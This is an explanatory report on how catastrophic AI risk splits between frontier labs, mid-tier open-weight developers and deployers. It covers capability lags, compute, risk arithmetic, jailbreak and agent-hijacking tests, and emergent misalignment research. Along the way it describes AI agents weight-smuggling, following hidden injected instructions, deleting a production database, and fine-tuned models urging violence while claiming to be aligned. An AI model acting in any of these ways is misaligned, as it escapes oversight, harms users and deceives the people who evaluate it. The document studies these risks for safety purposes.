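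The figure for gaming cards is the oldest in the table and applies to the most companies. In August 2025, anyone with a card that cost less than $2,500 could run a model that matched, on benchmarks, the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Mozilla has a more recent measurement, in points rather than months. In September 2026, the best model that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one server was 10 points below. So a company with a single server could get fairly close to the frontier without training anything.

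### Why the real gap may be wider

Leading developers don't release everything they build. Epoch and Raschka can only date a capability from its public release, and the developer may have had it for months by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to partners two weeks before everyone else, but developers rarely disclose how long they test a model before anyone outside the company sees it. This delay matters for the risk of a runaway system because a model can misbehave inside the company that trained it before any customer uses it.

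Test scores may also understate the gap. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and suggests that their developers optimize them more for public benchmarks. Small models are especially prone to this, so models that run on a gaming card may be more than 12 months behind.

Epoch's attempt to automate its own work is consistent with that. It gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks but fell short on those that needed judgment, while open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined ones. The sample is small, but the tasks are closer to what a company would ask of an agent than most benchmarks are.

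The lag also varies widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for a leading OpenAI model. When models had to retrieve several facts from a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89% right and DeepSeek V4-Pro got 41%. An agent that runs for weeks has to keep track of a lot of text, so a smaller company's model could nearly match the leaders on short tasks but be far behind in the persistence that would make a system hard to stop.

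Some errors make the gap look wider than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. But the gap is probably still wider than estimated, since unreleased models alone could add months to it.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points on its index in early 2026, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leaders speed up, a four-month lag will amount to more than 8 points, and they may be speeding up now. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and above the recent trend, but they caution that this is a single data point.

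### Who has the computers

Smaller developers are much further behind in computing power than in test scores. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone owns around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open-weight models, together owned just over 5%. Bogaart and her colleagues count chips by location rather than owner, and find that 72% of computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

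The companies that use these computers often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta were probably using less than half. Computing power is therefore highly concentrated among owners and rather less so among frontier developers, although Epoch expected the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic to grow faster than the world total in 2026.

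Test scores are only loosely related to the computing power used in training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 septillion calculations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 66 septillion, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. Leading developers have since used more computation. Our World in Data, a research publisher that uses Epoch's database, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 940 septillion, the highest estimate for any model. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, but about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate.

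Computing power matters even if a follower can get nearly the same benchmark score with a fraction of it, because the score measures how well one copy of a model does on one task. A company with ten times the computers can run ten times as many copies, or let each copy work longer on a problem. It can also try more ideas for its next model, so two companies with equal scores today may not have equal scores next year. Moonshot's own computers could not come close to running the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's scenario.

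This limit only partly applies to open-weight models, because they run on other people's computers. If the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, others control the rest, and some of it already runs models from followers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. OpenRouter handles only a small and unusual part of the market, since big customers often buy directly from developers.

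### Why followers improve without catching up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how abilities can spread quickly while the same few companies stay ahead. A dollar spent on training buys more performance every year because chips get cheaper and training methods get better. In the paper's model, this has two effects. An "access effect" lets more companies afford to reach any given level of ability. A "performance effect" lets each company achieve more with the same spending, and the biggest spenders still reach each new level first.

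Suppose that a leader spends $100 million on training a model and a follower spends $10 million, and that the cost of reaching any given level falls by two-thirds each year. The leader's current level will cost $33 million next year, $11 million the year after, and $10 million shortly after that, so the follower gets there in about 2.1 years. By then the leader's $100 million buys ten times as much as it used to, and the follower is still 2.1 years behind. In general,

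lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

where R is the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. Faster progress in efficiency shortens the lag but never removes it. If the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's, R rises and the lag gets longer.

Actual lags are much shorter than in this example. If Epoch's estimates are right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, using an eleventh of the computation. Better methods alone would explain that only if training had become about eleven times more efficient in half a year. More likely, several things contributed. Followers read published research, hire experienced staff, and sometimes train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Tuning to benchmarks may account for some of Moonshot's result, and the estimates of computation may be wrong.

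Companies that depend on copying the leaders would have trouble overtaking them, because they would have nothing left to copy once they caught up. They might also fall further behind if the leaders published less or made distillation harder. The current lag of a few months could grow or shrink.

Which of the two effects matters more depends on the kind of danger. Some abilities may become dangerous at a fixed level, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a weapon. Once a leader reaches that level, followers will probably reach it within months, and the number of companies that can do so will keep growing. The leaders might use the interval to prepare defences. But a runaway system has to hold out against people who have AI of their own, so the danger depends on its ability compared with theirs. A follower's model that could have outwitted everyone a year ago may face much better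 defences by the time it exists. Such a system is therefore most likely to appear first at the frontier, provided that the defenders have the better models and use them.

### The falling cost of using AI

The cost of using a finished model is also falling, and this affects many more companies than the cost of training one. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today will cost about 77 cents in a year and about 6 cents in two years. Lower prices for using a model do not bring a company closer to being able to build one like it.

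Other measures show a slower fall. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023) dropped about 60-fold in 45 months. At that rate, roughly threefold a year, the $10 task would cost about $3.40 after one year and $1.10 after two. Mozilla tracked the list price of a fixed amount of text, whereas Epoch looked at the cost of getting a given result, so the two rates need not agree. Prices can also rise, as in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its prices for model output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

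Followers' models are often cheaper than closed models of similar ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, but a customer could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help when a model fails by chance but not when it lacks the skill, so low prices make up for only part of the lag. Still, a company with a very small budget can now afford to leave an agent running all day, which until recently only a well-funded company could do.

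## How does the risk of catastrophe divide between a few leaders and many followers?

Let p_i be the chance that company i causes a catastrophe in a given year that nobody manages to contain. If one company's failure has no bearing on another's, the chance that at least one of them causes such a catastrophe is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

The term 1 − p_i is the chance that company i gets through the year without causing a catastrophe. Multiplying these terms together for all the companies (Π) gives the chance that none of them causes one, and subtracting that product from 1 gives P, the chance that at least one does. When every p_i is small, P is only slightly less than the sum of the p_i, so many small risks can add up to as much as a few large ones.

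Nobody knows the real probabilities. The figures in this example are invented, and only show how the calculation works.

| Group | Companies | Yearly chance for each | Contribution | What a 20% cut removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5 points | 0.49 points |
| Mid-tier developers | 20 | 0.05% | 1.0 point | 0.19 points |
| Deployers | 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |

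The contributions add up to 3.6 percentage points. The exact formula gives 3.54%, because simple addition double-counts years in which two companies both cause a catastrophe.

With these figures, a 20% cut in the leaders' risk reduces total risk 25 times as much as a 20% cut across all 100,000 deployers. Eliminating the deployers' risk would achieve no more than a 4% cut in the leaders' risk. Mid-tier developers, by contrast, account for more than a quarter of the total, although each is only a tenth as dangerous as a leader.

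The result for deployers depends almost entirely on each deployer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If that chance is one in 10 million, deployers as a group contribute 1.0 percentage point, the total rises to 4.41%, and a 20% cut in deployers' risk lowers the total as much as a 20% cut in mid-tier developers' risk. If it is one in a million, deployers contribute almost 10 points and are by far the most dangerous group. Even a decade without a catastrophe caused by a deployer would do little to settle which figure is right, because it would have a 99% chance of happening if the figure were one in 100 million and a 90% chance if it were one in 10 million. Companies have used capable agents for much less than a decade, and the agents keep changing.

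p_i is the chance that something goes badly wrong multiplied by the chance that nobody then stops it. A p_i of one in 100 million could mean that one deployer in 1,000 has a serious failure each year and that one in 100,000 of those failures is never contained. A deployer's precautions mostly affect the first chance. The second depends on how capable the model is and on everyone else's defences, so it could rise a great deal as models improve, even if the deployer changed nothing.

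### Shared models and early warnings

The formula assumes that companies fail independently, but thousands of deployers use the same few models. Suppose again that each of the 100,000 deployers has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies fail at different times during the year, and the rest of the world can deal with them one by one. If the cause is a flaw in a model they all use, there might instead be a one in 1,000 chance that all 100,000 fail in the same week. The average is 100 failures a year in both cases, but the second case is much harder to contain.

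*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, measured this kind of dependence on a small scale. In each of 1,600 trials, one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second agent then took over in the same workspace for up to eight more. The first agent broke the rules in 16.9% of trials and the second in 11.5%. Dependence made it more likely that both broke the rules (8.5% of trials, compared with about 2% if they had been independent) but less likely that at least one did (about 20%, compared with 26%). These agents shared a workspace, which companies seldom do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that only share a model.

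A shared flaw is mainly the model developer's job to fix, because the developer can fix it once for everybody. Deployers' precautions still help, provided they are not all the same, since companies that all buy the same monitoring product will miss the same problems.

Risks are also not independent because people react to what they see. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how developers might justify deploying advanced AI, considers the chance that one of a developer's many AI systems does something unacceptable without help from the others. It rejects the formula for n independent, identical risks, 1 − (1 − p)^n, because a developer that catches one system competently trying to smuggle out its own weights will watch all similar systems more closely. The risk is then roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

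Catching one attempt can greatly reduce the risk if it leads people to prevent later ones. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 50% chance of being caught, and a 49% chance of failing unnoticed. If none were prevented, 100 independent attempts would carry a 63% risk of at least one success. If people prevent all later attempts after they first catch one, the risk is 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%.

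A single developer can react like this because it controls all its own systems. Separate companies can do so only if whoever catches a dangerous attempt reports it and someone can act on everyone else's systems. A deployer that keeps good logs and reports a near miss to the developer might protect thousands of other companies. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts a company's precautions as reducing only its own risk.

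A developer with poor security could also raise the risk of catastrophe from many others, even if it never causes one itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that an AI system can continue to become more capable after it is leaked.

### When the least careful company decides the outcome

In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds that stretch. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. He contrasted it with missile batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming missile. A single hit saves the city, so its safety depends only on the best shot, and he called this a best-shot good.

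The worry that one careless company could cause a catastrophe makes sense only for companies that could each cause the whole catastrophe alone, and only if nobody else could contain it. Frontier developers are the most likely to fit this description. Some mid-tier developers may join them a few months later, along with a few deployers that give AI control of something like a power grid. A dental practice with a chatbot could not cause a catastrophe, however careless the dentist was.

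A few companies may account for most of a group's risk, which an average would hide. In the invented example, the 20 mid-tier developers had equal risks, but they would contribute the same 1.0 point if 19 of them had a risk of 0.01% and one had a risk of 0.81%. A 20% cut by the 19 careful companies would then remove about 0.04 points, while the same cut by the reckless one would remove 0.16. Voluntary precautions probably appeal most to the 19. The deployers' 0.1 points could likewise come entirely from ten companies with a risk of one in 10,000 each, and precautions at the other 99,990 would then have no effect on the total.

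Hirshleifer found that people left to themselves underprovide best-shot goods more than weakest-link goods. An islander who neglects his part of the wall floods everyone, including himself, while the crews of most missile batteries can rely on the best one. AI companies have a worse incentive than the islanders, because a company that skips precautions may release its product sooner and gain customers before anything goes wrong.

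The outcome can also depend on one company even when all of them are equally careful and well-meaning. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each judges separately whether the step would do more good than harm. Only one of them has to go ahead, so the decision falls to the most optimistic person, who is mistaken if the step is in fact harmful.

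Suppose that publishing the weights of a certain kind of model would be a disaster, and that each developer able to build one has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one developer publishes is 23% with five developers and 72% with 25, even though each developer is equally careful in both cases. These figures are too high if the developers all see the same test results, because they will then tend to be right or wrong together.

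Bostrom and his co-authors suggested that people in this position should defer to some extent to the others, for instance by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. A mid-tier developer could easily add that question to its release procedure. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a developer can cut off deployers that use its model over the internet, so the unilateralist's curse is much less of a concern for those deployers.

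### What a few months' warning is worth

Leaders reach each level of dangerous ability first, often in models that only their own staff use, and followers reach it about four months after the public release. Until followers catch up, only the leaders could cause the kind of catastrophe that the new abilities make possible. The calculation so far has left out this lag by treating all the companies as if they reached dangerous abilities at the same time.

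The followers still matter. At the invented rate of about 2.5% a year, the leaders together have a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe in the four months before the followers reach the same level. In the other 99.2% of cases, the followers catch up and their own precautions start to matter. The leaders' head start is valuable mainly because people can use it to prepare.

How much of a company's lead others can use to limit harm depends on when they learn about the new capability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* argues that society's ability to limit harm depends on the time between a laboratory telling governments about a catastrophic capability and malicious or irresponsible people getting it. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and a follower matches it four months after release, the company has a seven-month lead but everyone else gets only four months' notice.

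*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between deployments of important new capabilities with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. If new capabilities arrive every three months and a proper response takes nine, people will still be responding to each one when the next arrives. Safeguards could still be adequate, according to the paper, if existing restrictions already cover the new behaviour or companies hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. The gap between what AI can do and what people can control widens only if capability grows faster than control.

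### Can the leaders contain the followers?

Karnofsky compares developing powerful AI to a race through a minefield in which hitting a single mine endangers all the racers. Cautious developers have to move slowly enough to avoid the mines but quickly enough to stay ahead of incautious developers. He hopes that cautious developers and governments will together always be strong enough to contain the rest, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping the systems themselves. They might use safe AI to find and fix security holes, watch for dangerous projects, and compete for the money and allies that a runaway system would need.

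If this worked, good defences built by a few would protect everyone from the careless, making a weakest-link problem more like a best-shot one. Karnofsky is far from sure that it would work. He thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10% more effort than making a dangerous one, because so many developers might not make that effort.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives a more detailed plan for using the time. She calls the gap between the leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI. Governments could use it to help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to stockpile protective equipment. They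 could lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a dangerous ability or by predicting the ability earlier. Toner thinks trying to block the spread indefinitely would fail, because the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls so quickly that governments would have to monitor more and more people.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking, or securing critical infrastructure might take too long. She also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to technologies that give bad actors more powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that they could adapt to such machines.

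*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) is more pessimistic. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Byrnes argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack can be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The options he considers feasible are extreme, such as using force to prevent anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct.

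How much a better model helps a defender depends on the kind of attack. A defender with the better model can find software flaws first, and one patch can protect every computer that installs it, although hospitals, for example, may take months to do so. Defending against pathogens is far harder, because a small group could release one and the defender would have to protect billions of people. A defender that obeys the law also has fewer options than an attacker that ignores it. OpenAI could not lawfully break into a Chinese company's data centre to shut down a runaway AI system, however good its models were.

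Containment by AI also works only if the leaders' systems are trustworthy. If the same weaknesses in training affect every developer, those systems may be unreliable just when a follower's system gets out of control.

Byrnes's case is strongest for pathogens and for systems as capable as the defenders' own. Karnofsky's hope is more reasonable for a follower's runaway system that comes months after the leaders', which is the case that matters most for mid-tier developers. Even then, the risk from mid-tier developers in the invented example depends heavily on how many failures others can contain. Suppose the 0.05% risk for each mid-tier developer assumes that others contain nine failures in ten. If nobody could contain any, each developer's risk would be 0.5%, the same as a leader's, and the 20 developers would contribute almost 10 percentage points. If others could contain 99 in 100, the group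 would contribute only 0.1 points. Precautions by mid-tier developers therefore reduce the risk most if Byrnes is right.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Followers also affect how long the leaders can spend on their own precautions. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work that included alignment.

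In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a four-month lead paused for six weeks and its followers did not slow down, it would lose about a third of its lead, leaving a little over two and a half months.

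The real loss is probably smaller, because followers that learn from Claude's answers will have to wait longer for a better Claude. Better security may also protect more of the lead than the delay uses up, because anyone who stole the weights would catch up at once. But OpenAI and Google can carry on, so a delay by Anthropic alone does little to postpone more dangerous abilities.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was limited because researchers could keep using the best model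 already in use, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two.

A delay of 126 days is about as long as the lag in test scores. Followers would not necessarily catch up if only the leaders waited that long, because followers have far fewer computers for automated research. But the comparison suggests that the leaders cannot gain years of safety work without the followers' cooperation. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says he and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

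If they are right, a mid-tier developer can increase the danger by following closely enough to make the leaders hurry, even if it never builds a runaway system itself. A safety team at such a company would not relieve that pressure, but a credible commitment to slow down alongside the leaders would. In the formula, the commitment would lower the leaders' risk, not the risk of the company that made it. Deployers exert little of this pressure, except as customers who reward whichever developer releases the best model first.

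### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts estimated the probability of harm only for risks they knew about; 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 120 in dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, hacking, weapons design and self-replication. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, first assuming no new precautions and then assuming practical ones.

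| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These chances cannot simply be combined. If the 18 risks that the experts rated at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and they did not ask the experts about the joint probability. Some of the categories also overlap. A misaligned system that used its hacking ability to cause a disaster could belong under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

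The experts gave general-purpose developers and governance bodies median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, and deployers were in between for many risks. One expert compared the developers to social media platforms, which were "the best point of intervention" against misinformation even though individual users spread it.

The researchers reasoned for themselves that deployers act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harms. They did not ask the experts which precautions would work. The objection about scale is correct for any single deployer, but whether it holds for all of them together depends on the probability in the invented example, which is unknown. It holds if that probability is one in 100 million, but not if it is one in a million. The objection about timing is persuasive when the model itself supplies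 the dangerous ability, such as by explaining how to make a pathogen. It is weaker for accidents that depend on what the deployer connects the model to, because the deployer decides that before anything goes wrong.

Some of the experts' comments support this distinction. One recalled a story about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. That might cost a small company thousands of dollars, but the expert pointed out that the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem. Another expected many narrow agents, each with its own small misalignment, rather than a single superintelligence within five years. A third, discussing unreliable systems, said deployers are primarily responsible for matching the system to the task, but added that developers do not tell them clearly enough what the models can do.

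The probabilities may well be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts may also have imagined quite different precautions, because the researchers described the second scenario in one sentence.

Even an accurate estimate of the total risk would not show how it divides between companies. The invented example gives a 16.5% chance of catastrophe over five years, almost the same as the experts' figure for misalignment. This match is a coincidence and doesn't support the invented split, because the total would be the same whether leaders accounted for nearly all of the risk or only half of it.

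The responsibility ratings are better evidence about where to concentrate effort, although they partly reflect moral views about who ought to act. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers and governance bodies should keep the main responsibility and that others should add further layers of defence. They warn that when many share a responsibility, each may leave it to the rest. But they also think competition could weaken both groups, by putting cautious developers at a disadvantage and tempting developers to lobby for weaker rules. The further layers would then be most useful when developers and governance bodies were failing, provided that the layers did not depend on them.

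## How could a smaller company that builds or modifies models cause a catastrophe?

A smaller company could publish a model that someone else misuses, make a model behave badly by fine-tuning it, or build a specialised tool that helps somebody make a weapon. It could do any of these without intending harm, and each calls for a different precaution.

### Publishing a strong open-weight model

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days because it didn't have enough computers to meet demand. It still planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights made commercial sense because companies with more computers could run K3 for their own customers. That would spread the model much further than Moonshot could alone, and Moonshot could still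 sell access. So the shortage of computing power that holds mid-tier developers back also gives them a reason to publish their weights.

A developer that only sells access to its model can watch for suspicious use, close an account or withdraw the model. It can't do this with copies of the weights that people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, including its training to refuse dangerous requests. The model could then help a criminal attack computer networks or plan an attack with a pathogen. Releasing the weights would also make a runaway agent harder to stop, because the developer could not switch off an agent that runs on someone else's copy.

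Some mid-tier models had weak safeguards to begin with. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The American models complied with 8%. In July 2026, CAISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But when the testers stated no malicious purpose, it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing an attack on a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were right.

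In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro for help with chemical, biological and computer attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, and with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards.

These percentages matter most when people use a model through its developer's own service. For published weights, they give only a lower bound on the danger, as CAISI points out, because users can remove the model's refusals. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore needs to know what the model could do without safeguards.

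In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes report that K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

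CAISI has also found other Chinese models to be capable but behind American ones. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In May 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that China trailed the United States by about eight months.

The main precaution is to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it, and to delay or withhold the weights if it proves too dangerous. The developer can sell access in the meantime. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model. The two institutes published their results four days before the weights were due, which left little time for Moonshot to reconsider or for anyone else to prepare. Few governments are ready to make this decision for developers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed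 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in an area that includes the governance of open-source AI.

Some safety training remains useful after a developer publishes a model's weights, because honest users have no reason to remove it. One example is training a model to resist hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. A mid-tier developer that does this protects every deployer that uses the weights. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. By contrast, CAISI never managed to hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly available attacks, though the model held out for fewer rounds than American closed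 models against attacks designed for the test.

However, if one developer withholds its weights, this may achieve little, because others will soon publish a similar model. By Raschka's measurements, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December 2026. So if Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, the best open-weight model would have been at most 84 days further behind the leaders. AISI points out that the lag between the leaders and open-weight models also gives defenders some notice, though this helps less against pathogens than against hacking.

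### When fine-tuning spoils a model

A company that modifies a model can damage it without realising. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity. A version trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow, flawed task.

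Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was reasonably coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. It was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

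Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code. But a software company might fine-tune a coding assistant on its own old code that contains security holes, and a financial company might fine-tune one on records of bad advice.

Some models are much more likely than others to become misaligned in this way. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each twice from different random starting points. Three models became misaligned in one of the two runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did in both. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern because its experiments lowered alignment in all four large models tested.

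Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened after training on flawed data. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, where the training method may have left much of the model untouched, to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which also lost some of its general ability. But their largest model had only 70 billion parameters, so they could not test whether insecure code mainly affects models above 200 billion. After training on insecure code, their models gave practically no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, as Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models would predict. Training on incorrect financial advice did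 make them misbehave, so some kinds of flawed data can still affect small models.

Superficial features of the training data also affect misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote flawed advice as code and flawed code as advice while keeping the content the same, which reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 40 examples of good financial advice at first seemed to repair a misaligned model and keep it well behaved through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and more bad advice could misalign the model again.

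### What a modifier can do about it

A company can clean its training data and, in case it misses some flaws, save copies of the model during training so that it can go back to an early one. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment, and the model still learned at least 90% of the task. The task was writing insecure code, however, and a company that stopped early when training a useful skill might keep a different share of it.

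Ordinary tests can miss the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, which is closer to what a company with some flawed data would do. When a fifth of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told it to format its answers like the code in its training data. Further training on as many as 10,000 good examples also hid the problem without removing it. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

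A company that modifies a model should therefore include questions that resemble its own training data. It can choose them before training with a method from Li and colleagues, who measured how close the original model's internal representation of each question was to its representation of the training data. The closer the two were, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

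Asking the model about itself is a much worse test. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six versions of one model, each on a different kind of flawed data. When asked which description fit them better, three of the versions always chose that of an aligned AI. Yet when each of these three was given every test question ten times, it gave at least one harmful answer to at least 65% of the questions.

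### Misbehaving or out of control?

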